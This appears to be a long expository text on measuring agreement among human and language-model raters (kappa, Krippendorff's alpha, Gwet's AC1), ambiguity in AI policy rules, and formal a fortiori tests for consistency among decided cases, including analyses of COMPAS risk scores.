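| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

If two raters agree on 90 of 100 requests and each approves half of them, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. If they still agree on 90 but each approves 95, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095, or about −0.05.

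Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It pools the verdicts of all the raters to work out Dₑ. As Menzner and Leidner (2026) explain in *Multi-Label Agreement*, alpha also works with any number of raters, allows for missing verdicts, and lets the researcher decide how far apart two verdicts are, so that exam scores of 7 and 8 can count as closer than 1 and 8. With two possible verdicts and a large sample, Dₑ is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of all verdicts that are approvals. This is the lottery formula from the discussion of Priest's reworded complaints, where GPT-4o-mini's decisions about money had an alpha of about 0.76.

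Gwet's AC1 keeps the form of kappa but uses a different chance term. With two possible verdicts, Pₑ is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5 and shrinks as one verdict becomes more common. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Gwet objected that kappa's chance term can range from 0 to 1 when it should not exceed 0.5. When nearly all requests get approved, chance agreement under AC1 is only 9.5%, so AC1 comes to 0.89.

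### When one verdict dominates

The second column shows 90% raw agreement, even though each rater refused five requests and they had no refusals in common. This is alarming if the requests that deserve refusal are the dangerous ones.

But the kappa of −0.05 depends on only ten requests. If the raters still refused five each, each shared refusal would raise kappa by about 0.21, and five would raise it to 1. Because so few cases can change kappa this much, it needs a large sample.

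Kappa also depends on the mix of cases, a pattern known as the prevalence effect. Suppose two raters each reach the right verdict on 95% of requests and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of requests whatever the mix. If half the requests deserve refusal, their kappa is 0.81. If only 5% do, it falls to 0.45, although the raters are no less accurate. This makes it hard to compare kappas from different sets of cases.

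When one rater gives the same verdict every time, kappa is exactly zero, however often the other rater agrees. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where two annotators checked a model's output and found most of it correct. The paper treats the zero as an artefact and concludes from raw agreement and AC1 that the annotators were reliable. They may have been, but an annotator who always gives the same verdict has not shown that they can spot a mistake.

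Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 for general use. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials, nearly all of which randomised individual patients rather than whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. Kappa was low because the evaluators hardly ever agreed on which trials randomised communities, so its value is less absurd than it looks. They chose "community" ten times in total, and the published counts imply that two of them chose it for the same trial only once.

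AC1 has the opposite weakness. Menzner and Leidner point out that it can be positive even when raters choose independently of each other. Two raters who each independently approved 95% of requests at random would have an expected AC1 of about 0.90, slightly higher than that of the raters in the second column.

Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting it with the raw agreement, the share of each verdict and at least one alternative coefficient. They also advise looking at agreement on each verdict separately, which is probably the most useful step. In the second column, 180 of the 190 approvals matched an approval by the other rater, but none of the ten refusals matched a refusal.

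Researchers often describe coefficients in words using Landis and Koch's scale, which labels 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these bands were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says the bands are also unsuitable for AC1. One set of psychiatric diagnoses had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, so the scale would label the same agreement moderate by kappa and substantial by AC1.

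### Perfect agreement with unequal treatment

Agreement coefficients cannot detect an inconsistency that the raters share. Suppose two raters judge 50 pairs of requests for help with a locked phone, and each pair has one request about a mother's phone and one about a father's. If both raters would help with every mother's phone but no father's, then kappa, alpha and AC1 are all 1, even though the flip rate is 100%.

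If both had helped with all 100 phones, they would have treated every pair alike, but kappa would be undefined because chance agreement would also be 100% and the formula would divide zero by zero.

### Language models as safety judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge whether other models' answers are safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six such judges. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 requests about topics such as violence, crime and self-harm. The judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe, whether it refused the request and whether it gave warnings.

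On the English advice, the judges' verdicts about safety matched 73.8% of the time, but alpha was −0.04. On the violence set, their safety verdicts matched 92.0% of the time and alpha was 0.60. The judges agreed most about whether a response to a violent request was a refusal (alpha 0.90), probably because refusals are easy to recognise. For the safety of advice, alpha was also slightly below zero in the five other languages tested. However, every figure for advice in Farsi is identical to the French one, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

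Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and alpha to the dominance of one verdict, but a single judge may account for much of the disagreement. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the advice unsafe because it held that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. If 73.8% is the average over pairs of judges, about 15% of all verdicts were "unsafe", and Haiku must have given more than half of them. A developer who saw only the alpha might conclude that all six judges were unreliable, when one of them was applying a stricter standard. Recalculating alpha without each judge in turn would help to distinguish general unreliability from one judge's stricter standard.

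The study also checked whether each judge gave the same verdict on a response in all six languages. For the safety of advice, Command A's verdicts matched 98.7% of the time and Haiku's only 80.0%, yet Command A had an alpha of 0.09 and Haiku 0.58. Command A gave nearly every response the same verdict, so even a few changes between languages brought its alpha close to zero. GPT-4o-mini, which was judging its own responses, gave the same verdict every time, so its raw agreement was perfect and its alpha was undefined.

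### One model's agreement with itself

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) used alpha to measure how well a model agrees with itself when it judges the same text three times. This gives a noise floor that is corrected for chance. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and Qwen3 32B. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article, their alphas were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79, respectively. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, with ties allowed, the alphas were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations.

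These are older open models, and current ones may be more consistent. But the check matters for any panel of models, because two models with the same tendencies on every case would agree with each other only as often as each agrees with itself. A researcher who never repeats a question could mistake random variation in their answers for a difference in standards.

On the summaries, the majority verdict of three runs matched human labels better than a single run did. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, rose by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off random sampling makes the models less accurate. Their evidence for this is weak, because accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the typical variation between runs.

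### Three examiners and 26 models

Models can agree with one another much more than experts do, but this doesn't always mean that they judge better. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) ran a mock Thai bar exam. Three trained examiners and three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) graded the same 15 essay answers. For each essay, all six had the same question, official grading rules and model answer.

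| Answers | Alpha, three examiners | Alpha, three models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| First and third questions (10 answers) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second question (5 answers) | −0.34 | 0.68 |

The whole gap came from the second question, mostly from three answers. In all three, the candidate reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but did not cite the decisive provision, an exception for people who deal with the company in good faith. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 7 or 8 points out of 10 with good reasoning and 0 or 1 with unusable reasoning. The rules do not cover missing citations. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

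The three models gave these answers between 5.5 and 7 points. All three mentioned the missing provision every time, so they had noticed the same omission as the examiners but, like the majority, did not consider it fatal. The researchers then added 23 more models. Of the 26, 22 gave the three answers an average of about 5 or more. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came close to the strict examiner, and the other three models fell in between. No model consistently scored the answers as that examiner did.

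Fifteen answers are too few for precise estimates. The 95% interval for alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71 for the examiners and from 0.54 to 0.91 for the models. The strict reading comes from a single examiner, so the study can't show how common it is among Thai examiners. It does show that a high alpha can come from raters who all fill a gap in the rules the same way. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that developers who choose a judge model for its agreement with a human panel will tend to select the majority's reading and reject any model that shares the minority's.

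### Using disagreement to find unclear rules

The examiners disagreed because the grading rules had a gap, and a tester can search for such gaps. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues did this with 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. They took 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, and had five open models decide whether each reply complied with a rule. To save computation, they tested all 56 rules on 1,000 of the conversations and used the full 5,000 only for the five most divisive rules.

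They measured disagreement across models with entropy, the measure van Nuenen and Sachdeva used for repeated runs. With two possible verdicts, a unanimous panel of five scores 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split scores 0.97.

The panel was divided on more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules, and on over 85% for two of those. One of the two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other requires it to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

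A panel counts as divided if just one of the five models dissents, so the 20 rules may be less ambiguous than they seem. If each model independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, the panel would be divided on half the conversations. The 85% figures are harder to explain this way, since each model would have to depart from the usual verdict about a third of the time.

The researchers may also have created some of the ambiguity. Under Anthropic's principles, a model compares two responses and chooses, for example, the one that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". He and colleagues turned this into a requirement that every response support and encourage these things. One model could reject a pasta recipe because it doesn't mention brotherhood, and another could accept it because nothing in it is hostile to brotherhood. The original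 principle avoids this problem because the model only has to choose which of two responses does better.

To fix an unclear rule, a policy's maintainers need to know which words led raters to disagree. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had models cite the parts of the social network Bluesky's moderation policy that supported their verdicts. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 reached the same verdict, they cited similar rules, with a rank correlation of 0.82. When they disagreed, the correlation was 0.58. On posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen considered safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. The maintainers can then clarify how the definition and the exceptions fit together.

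### Rewriting the rules

He and colleagues automated the rewriting of rules. They had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge conversations under 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly to serve its purpose. They then gave a smaller model conversations on which the methods led to different verdicts, and it proposed ten new versions of the rule. The researchers kept the version with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process until the gains became negligible. They also trained a model to do the rewriting, rewarding it for lower entropy and for staying close to the original text.

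| Original rule | Revised rule | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 → 0.033 |

He and colleagues measured these large reductions on conversations they had not used to rewrite the rules. Most of their seven human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in the selected revisions. Still, the first two rules changed from duties to prohibitions. A neutral description of medieval torture methods arguably breaks the original rule because it does not oppose torture, but it satisfies the revised rule because it does not promote torture.

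A prohibition is also easy to satisfy in an ordinary conversation. The pasta recipe, for example, clearly infringes nobody's privacy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rules that nearly every response obeys. A rule that every response obeyed would have zero entropy but no effect. It would help to include a positive control, such as a set of responses that clearly break the original rule and should still break the new one.

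Another remedy is to leave the rule unchanged and give every model the same method of interpretation. He and colleagues tried this with the panel of five models and the five rules that divided them most. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no method to follow. Most methods reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

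Narrowing the set of permitted methods can increase disagreement, although He et al. reason that it can only lower it. Suppose 11 of 12 methods lead to "complies" and one leads to "violates". If a developer permitted only the method that leads to "violates" and one of the others, interpreters would split evenly. Prescribing a single method avoids the split, but the choice of method can then decide the verdict.

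### Longer definitions

Berlin and Swanda (2026) wrote much longer rules in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells AI security tools, and needed consistent labels for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Their definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with required elements, exceptions and worked examples. When models from different companies label a conversation differently, an AI system traces the difference to a passage in the definition and drafts a change. A person then accepts, modifies or rejects the change.

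The paper compares full definitions with one-paragraph definitions on 1,200 WildChat conversations per category, weighting the results to match ordinary traffic. Each model judged separately whether someone intended harm and whether the conversation contained harmful material. On harassing intent, GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 22.9 conversations per 1,000 under the one-paragraph definition and 0.4 under the full definition, the 57-fold reduction that the paper highlights.

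The 57-fold reduction in disagreement is the largest among 30 comparisons between Opus and another model. The median reduction was about fivefold, and for harmful content in the hate speech category, disagreement between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000. The 57-fold figure is also imprecise because its denominator is close to zero.

The prevalence effect could explain some of the improvement. The long definitions contain many exceptions, such as those for fiction without a real target and for hostility towards an AI, so models probably flag fewer conversations. If two models each flag one conversation in 1,000, they can disagree on at most two, even if they never flag the same one. Berlin and Swanda report raw disagreement, and in one category they had as few as 16 positive cases under the full definition. Agreement on the flagged conversations alone would be more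 informative.

Majumdar and colleagues found that detailed rules led models to flag less, by roughly half on Bluesky posts. Measured against human labels, the models' F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms, improved by up to 25%. In that study, at least, the models seem to have agreed more with people because they raised fewer false alarms.

Berlin and Swanda also gave their full definitions to human annotators, who labelled 392 conversations from a safety benchmark. For non-violent crime, three annotators disagreed on 301 conversations per 1,000, while three leading models disagreed on 84. For harassment, the rates were close, at 43 for the annotators and 38 for the models. Some annotators filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, instead of judging whether it met the definition they had been given. People may therefore need simpler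 forms as much as shorter definitions.

The three leading models still disagreed 191 times on the WildChat conversations. In most of the disagreements checked by hand, each model relied on a different provision of the same document. Common examples included role-play involving real people and slurs quoted for educational purposes. A human reader could settle these only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the definitions did not specify clearly enough. Because each model judged each conversation only once, some disagreements may be noise.

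Berlin and Swanda haven't released their definitions, which contain examples of harmful conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Given that and their commercial interest, the 57-fold figure shouldn't carry much weight. The claim that detailed definitions help models agree is much more credible, since disagreement fell in all 30 comparisons.

### Whether disagreement should disappear

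*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) objects to treating disagreement as a defect. It defines "ambiguity collapse" as a model choosing one meaning for a word that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the debate through which people would normally settle the question. Its example is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to find library books depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case under that description, but a plain yes or no from the model hides this.

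Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply the objection directly to He and colleagues. They see models disagreeing in 85% of conversations about what serves humanity's benefit as a sign that reasonable people disagree too. Whoever applies the rule is in effect making a moral choice, and rewriting the rule until the models agree makes that choice without anyone having to defend it. They would find unanimous models even more troubling, because one reading would then look like the only correct one. The Thai exam is an example, since a developer who saw only the 26 models' scores would hardly suspect that a trained examiner considered the missing citation fatal.

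A vague rule doesn't protect the minority's reading, because a candidate's grade then depends on who marks the paper. In an exam with 30 points and a pass mark of 15, one candidate's answer earned 1 point from one examiner and 8 from another. It would be fairer to candidates if every examiner applied the same reading, whichever one it was. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful, while He and colleagues accept that ambiguity sometimes has value.

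The remaining dispute is mostly about who should choose and whether others can see and challenge the choice. The objection on this point is much stronger against automated rewriting, where a program selects whichever wording produces the least disagreement, than against Berlin and Swanda's process, where a person approves each change but the public can't read the result. The Thai Bar Council could go further by publishing a rule on missing citations, with its reasons, so that candidates and examiners could argue against it.

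Measuring disagreement can also help preserve it where it is legitimate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a proposal by Dave Wilner in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of a policy. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the people responsible for the policy, who can clarify the wording if it was careless or make a deliberate choice if the disagreement is about values.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest giving models decided examples instead of abstract definitions. A model would determine whether a new post is more like those that moderators allowed or those they removed, much as a common-law judge compares cases. This would let the meaning of a term such as "hate speech" develop case by case, but the examples can guide the model only if they don't contradict one another.

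## A formal test for contradictory precedents

Developers who guide a system with decided cases need to know whether those cases contradict one another. In an ordered-pair test, a tester gives a live model a case and a stronger version of it, and developers can apply the same idea to recorded verdicts. Researchers in AI and law developed the theory for court decisions, but it works for any collection of precedents with two possible verdicts.

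The test compares cases by their factors. A factor is a feature that always favours the same verdict. In a trade-secret dispute, for example, security measures favour the company that claims the secret, and its voluntary disclosure of the information favours the other side. HYPO, a 1980s program that generated arguments about trade-secret cases, popularised this way of describing cases, according to van Woerkom's doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025). Someone has to read each case and mark its factors, which can introduce errors.

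Suppose a shop has decided two requests for a refund.

| | Factors for a refund | Factors against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Defective | Heavily used, late | Approved |
| Case B | Defective, within the time limit | Heavily used | Denied |

Case B has every factor for a refund that Case A has, plus one more, and it has fewer factors against. If A deserved a refund, then B did too. This is an a fortiori conflict. To define it exactly, write A⁺ for the set of factors in case A that favour approval and A⁻ for the set that favours denial. An approved case A and a denied case B conflict if

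A⁺ ⊆ B⁺ and B⁻ ⊆ A⁻,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Two cases with identical factors and opposite verdicts also meet this definition.

The shop has recorded one fact twice here, since being on time is the opposite of being late. This is harmless because the test checks whether one set contains another, not how many factors each has. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, point out that the number of factors depends on how the analyst describes the facts, and one factor may easily outweigh several.

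### Comparing every approval with every denial

The algorithm is short:

1. Mark the factors in each case.
2. Compare each approved case with each denied case, using the definition above.
3. List every pair that conflicts.
4. Count the cases that appear in at least one conflict and divide by the total.

With 400 approvals and 600 denials, this takes 240,000 comparisons, which is trivial for a computer. When a new verdict arrives, the shop only has to compare it with the cases decided the other way. In *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) define a new verdict as respecting a consistent collection of precedents only if adding the verdict keeps the collection consistent.

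The share of cases in conflict can exaggerate the problem. If the shop once approved a very weak request, and that approval conflicts with 60 denials in a collection of 100 cases, then 61% of the cases are in conflict, even though reversing the one approval would remove every conflict. So it helps to report the smallest number of verdicts the shop would have to change to remove every conflict. This equals the size of the largest set of conflicts in which no two share a case, which standard matching software can find quickly. If the list of factors is right, at least that many verdicts are wrong.

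The share also tends to grow with the size of the collection. Suppose a case has a 1% chance of conflicting with any given case decided the other way, and these chances are independent. With ten such cases, it has about a 10% chance of conflicting with at least one. With 500, the chance is about 99%. A large collection can therefore look much less consistent than a small one by the same decision-maker.

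Missing facts can hide a contradiction. Suppose an approval's record mentions only that the item was defective and the return was late, and a denial's record mentions only that the customer had a receipt and had used the item heavily. The two records have no facts in common, so the test finds no conflict. Then a customer with a receipt makes a late return of a defective, heavily used item. If each earlier decision rested on its recorded facts alone, as van Woerkom assumes for incomplete records, one requires an approval and the other a denial. Van Woerkom calls this an "inconsistency waiting to happen". A shop that records "unknown" separately from "absent" can at least find the records where this might occur.

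### How many factors to record

A list with too few factors produces false conflicts. For example, the customer in Case B may have already claimed ten refunds that year, which the shop's policy counts against her. Once the shop adds "repeated claims" to its list, Case B has a factor against a refund that Case A lacks, and the conflict disappears.

Adding a factor can remove conflicts but never create one, because each factor is another condition a pair must meet to conflict. With enough factors, hardly any case is at least as strong as another on all of them, so hardly any pair can conflict. Suppose each factor is present in half of all cases, independently of the others. For a factor that favours approval, the comparison fails only if A has it and B lacks it, which happens a quarter of the time. For a factor that favours denial, it fails only if B has it and A lacks it, which is equally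 likely. The chance that B is at least as strong as A on all k factors is therefore (3/4)ᵏ.

The table shows what this means for a shop that decides each case by tossing a coin and ends up with 100 approvals and 100 denials.

| Factors recorded | Chance that B is at least as strong as A | Expected conflicts among 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 3,164 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 563 |
| 20 | 0.32% | 32 |
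| 30 | 0.018% | 2 |
| 40 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

With 40 factors, a shop that decided refunds by coin toss would usually have no conflicts. To check for this, an evaluator can shuffle the verdicts among the cases many times and count the conflicts each time. If the real verdicts produce about as many conflicts as the shuffled ones, the low count comes from the number of factors. A shop that denies every refund also has no conflicts, and shuffling can't help there because its verdicts are all the same.

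The evaluator should also settle the list of factors before looking for conflicts. Someone who sees the conflict first can nearly always find some difference between the two cases and call it a factor. An evaluator who keeps to a fixed list should expect some conflicts. Horty and Bench-Capon cite research showing that a single theory rarely explains every case in a substantial collection, and they add that assigning factors is partly subjective.

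### When a verdict comes with a reason

The plain test treats a verdict as a judgment on all the factors together, and researchers call the theory behind it the *result model*. The philosopher John Horty, who formulated this model, also proposed a *reason model*, in which each precedent records the factors that the decision-maker relied on as its reason. The verdict ranks that reason above all the opposing factors in the case.

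Suppose the shop decides two more requests and explains each decision.

| | Factors for a refund | Factors against | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case C | Defective, receipt | Late | Approved because defective |
| Case D | Defective | Late, heavily used | Denied because late |

The two decisions pass the plain test. Case D is weaker than Case C because it has no receipt and the item is heavily used, so the shop could reasonably approve C and deny D. But the shop's reasons contradict each other, because it held that a defect outweighs lateness in Case C and held the opposite in Case D.

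Formally, an approved case A with reason U and a denied case B with reason V conflict if

U ⊆ B⁺ and V ⊆ A⁻.

In words, the reason for each verdict was also present in the other case. The reason model finds every conflict that the plain test finds, and may find more. Van Woerkom proves that an analyst can get the same answer as the reason model by deleting from each case the winning side's factors that the decision did not rely on, then running the plain test. Here she would delete the receipt from Case C and the heavy use from Case D. That leaves two requests for defective, late items, one approved and one denied.

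A reason that cites fewer factors commits the shop to more. If the shop had denied Case D because the item was both late and heavily used, the decision would not conflict with Case C, because the item in Case C was not heavily used. A decision-maker can therefore look more consistent simply by citing every factor that supports the verdict, but its decisions then give less guidance for later cases.

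The reason model also depends on the stated reasons being the actual ones. A language model will explain its verdict when asked, but van Woerkom cites research showing that such explanations don't always reflect what produced the answer. A conflict between two explanations might then reveal little about how the language model decides. The plain test avoids this problem because it uses only the facts and the verdicts.

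### Distinguishing a precedent

A court doesn't have to follow a precedent that resembles the case before it if it can *distinguish* the precedent by pointing to a relevant difference that justifies another verdict. The difference must weaken the case for the precedent's verdict. For example, a shop that refunded a late customer can't deny a refund to a similar customer on the ground that she was on time, because being on time strengthens her claim.

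The two models differ on which differences between cases justify a different decision. Suppose Case C is the only precedent, and a customer without a receipt returns a defective item late. Under the result model, the shop may deny the refund because the missing receipt makes this case weaker than C. Under the reason model, the shop may not deny it, because it approved C on the basis of the defect alone, and the only factor against the new customer is lateness, which the defect outweighed in C.

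If the customer had also smashed the screen, the shop could distinguish C under either model. It could deny the refund because of the smashed screen, or because of the smashed screen and the lateness together, but not because of the lateness alone. Horty and Bench-Capon explain that a reason may outweigh each of two factors in separate cases without outweighing both at once. For example, a shop that has ranked a defect above lateness, and separately above heavy use, can still decide that lateness and heavy use together outweigh the defect.

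Distinguishing is sometimes an excuse for an arbitrary verdict. The reason model offers some protection, because a decision to distinguish creates a new ranking of reasons. If the shop denies a refund because a smashed screen outweighs a defect, the next customer with a smashed screen can expect the same treatment, and the shop will contradict itself if it approves her request because of the defect.

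### Testing the theory on datasets

In an earlier article, also called *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2024), van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues applied the result model to several datasets. They used a version that allows features with more than two values, such as age. If youth and earlier offences both raise the risk of reoffending, a court that has judged a 30-year-old with five earlier offences to be at high risk must judge a 24-year-old with ten to be at high risk too.

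The researchers determined the direction of each feature statistically, using either the feature's own correlation with the outcome or logistic regression, which estimates the effects of all the features together. They defined consistency as the share of cases, after removing duplicates, that are not in any conflict.

| Dataset | Cases | Consistency, using correlation | Consistency, using regression |
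|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a phone company | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
| University admission | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Reoffending, age and earlier offences only | 1,342 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The same, relabelled by a fixed rule | 907 | 100% | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% |
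| Welfare benefit, four features only | 32,876 | 67.3% | 66% |

Only the reoffending records are clearly real. They come from the ProPublica collection that Fluri and colleagues used for their bail test and include people scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program. The customer, admission and mushroom data are largely synthetic, and fixed formulas produced the labels for tort law and welfare.

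The reoffending label records whether a person committed a new offence within two years. Reoffending is not a decision based on precedent, so the poor result of 8.1% does not measure anyone's decisions. A 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences did not reoffend, while a 49-year-old woman with none did. According to the published counts, 4,061 of the 5,873 cases conflict with one or the other of these two cases.

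To test decisions instead of outcomes, the researchers replaced the outcomes with the predictions of a simple rule. It predicted reoffending for people aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Consistency rose from 4.2% to 100%. The test therefore distinguishes a consistent rule from inconsistent outcomes, at least when each feature counts in one direction, but it doesn't measure how well the rule predicts.

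The test can find inconsistency in correctly labelled cases when a feature does not always favour the same outcome. In the welfare data, a fictional benefit helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be less than 50 units away if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 units away if the spouse is an out-patient, so distance counts against some claims and in favour of others. A formula labelled every claim correctly, yet only 48.5% of the cases were consistent under the regression method. The correlation method gave 71.1%, but only because it happened to assign distance a tiny effect in the opposite direction. When the researchers removed distance, type of patient and sex, and relabelled the claims by the remaining conditions, consistency was 100%.

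The overall figure can also hide differences between verdicts. In the version with four features, 86.4% of the denied claims were consistent under one method, but none of the approved claims were, because a single denial conflicted with every approved claim. It would be sensible to report the figure separately for each verdict.

The same problem is milder in tort law. Under the formula, breaking a statute can make an act wrongful, but it can also defeat a claim if the statute was not meant to prevent that kind of damage. This probably explains the missing 1.4%. An analyst can sometimes repair such a list by turning the combination into a single factor, such as "in-patient at a nearby hospital", which always favours the claim.

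Consistency may have risen under regression mainly because far fewer cases were comparable, as happens when a list has too many factors. Van Woerkom and colleagues call a case a *landmark* if no other case with the same verdict already settles it. In the phone-company data, the number of landmarks rose from 1,259 to 6,009 under regression, which is 86% of the cases. The researchers instead take the higher consistency figures as a sign that regression is the better way to choose directions.

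Landmarks also help reviewers find mistakes. Any case that conflicts with another also conflicts with a landmark, so a reviewer can start with the landmarks, of which the reoffending data had only 88. A landmark is not necessarily a mistake, though, because sound decisions at the edge of a rule are often landmarks too.

### The COMPAS risk scores

In the 2025 thesis, van Woerkom turned from what defendants did to the scores COMPAS gave them. These scores are a program's decisions, so it is reasonable to expect precedent-like consistency from them. Van Woerkom extended the definition to cover numerical scores. A score is inconsistent if someone at least as risky on every recorded input received a lower score, or if someone no riskier on any input received a higher one.

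The program's developers have said its scores come from linear equations. Van Woerkom proves that a large family of such models, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total into a score, is always 100% consistent if the analyst has the right inputs and directions, because raising the risk on any input can only push the total one way. But the raw scores for reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court were all 0% consistent.

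Van Woerkom thinks the most likely explanation is that the dataset lacks inputs that COMPAS used, such as a measure of drug problems. If one defendant has fewer offences than another but a serious drug problem, a higher score for him may be consistent, but it looks like a contradiction without the drug measure. The definition is also very strict for raw scores, because the smallest difference counts and one conflicting person is enough. The 0% is therefore weak evidence that COMPAS treated similar people differently.

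A second analysis had a better list of inputs. COMPAS also recommends a supervision level from 1 to 4, based mainly on the risk scores. In about 12,000 records, these recommendations were 81% consistent when van Woerkom used the raw risk scores as inputs, and 100% consistent when he used decile scores, which place each person in one of ten bands relative to a comparison group.

That should be impossible if the bands simply group the raw scores. Van Woerkom proves that grouping an input's values can't raise consistency, and may lower it, because grouping makes more pairs of cases comparable. But COMPAS had used several comparison groups to set the bands, so a lower raw score could fall in a higher band. One defendant with a raw reoffending score of 0.14 was in band 7, while another with a score of 0.11 was in band 8. The second defendant was lower on all three raw scores, yet COMPAS recommended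 level 4 supervision for him and level 3 for the first.

Van Woerkom reconstructed three groups for the reoffending score by looking for conversions that could not have come from the same group. Some of the reconstructed groups were more than 99.5% male, although the reconstruction algorithm had no information about sex. COMPAS therefore probably used separate groups for men and women. Many earlier studies had compared the bands as if they were all on one scale.

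So COMPAS was perfectly consistent with one list of inputs and inconsistent for about a fifth of people with another. The right list depends on whether a court should compare a defendant with everyone or only with people of the same sex, which can't be determined from a consistency score.

### Drawing conclusions from contradictory precedents

If respecting precedent means keeping the collection consistent, then one old contradiction makes every new verdict impermissible, because the collection will still be inconsistent whatever the verdict is. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, calls this result absurd and studies a suggestion by Horty that avoids it. Under the revised rule, a decision-maker must not add any new contradiction between reasons. If the collection is already consistent, this is the same as the original rule.

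Canavotto proves that the revised rule always permits at least one verdict, so precedents can never require both an approval and a denial. The proof also leads to a simple check: a proposed decision is forbidden if some precedent defeats it and none supports it.

- A precedent *defeats* the proposal if it went the other way, its reason is present in the new case, and the reason for the proposal was present in the precedent.
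- A precedent *supports* the proposal if it had the same verdict, its reason is part of the reason for the proposal, and the new case has no opposing factors that the precedent lacked.

In the collection described earlier, an assistant helped a user unlock her dead mother's phone but refused a user whose father had died. We can suppose that in both cases the owner had died and the assistant could not check the story, and that it helped because of the first fact and refused because of the second. If a third user asks about her grandmother's phone in the same circumstances, one precedent supports each verdict and the other defeats it, so either verdict is permissible.

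Suppose the third user adds that her grandmother left the phone to someone else, which is a new factor against helping. The father's case still defeats a decision to help, but the mother's case no longer supports one, because nobody else had a claim to her phone. The assistant must therefore refuse, which shows that this pair of precedents can settle some requests even though the two contradict each other.

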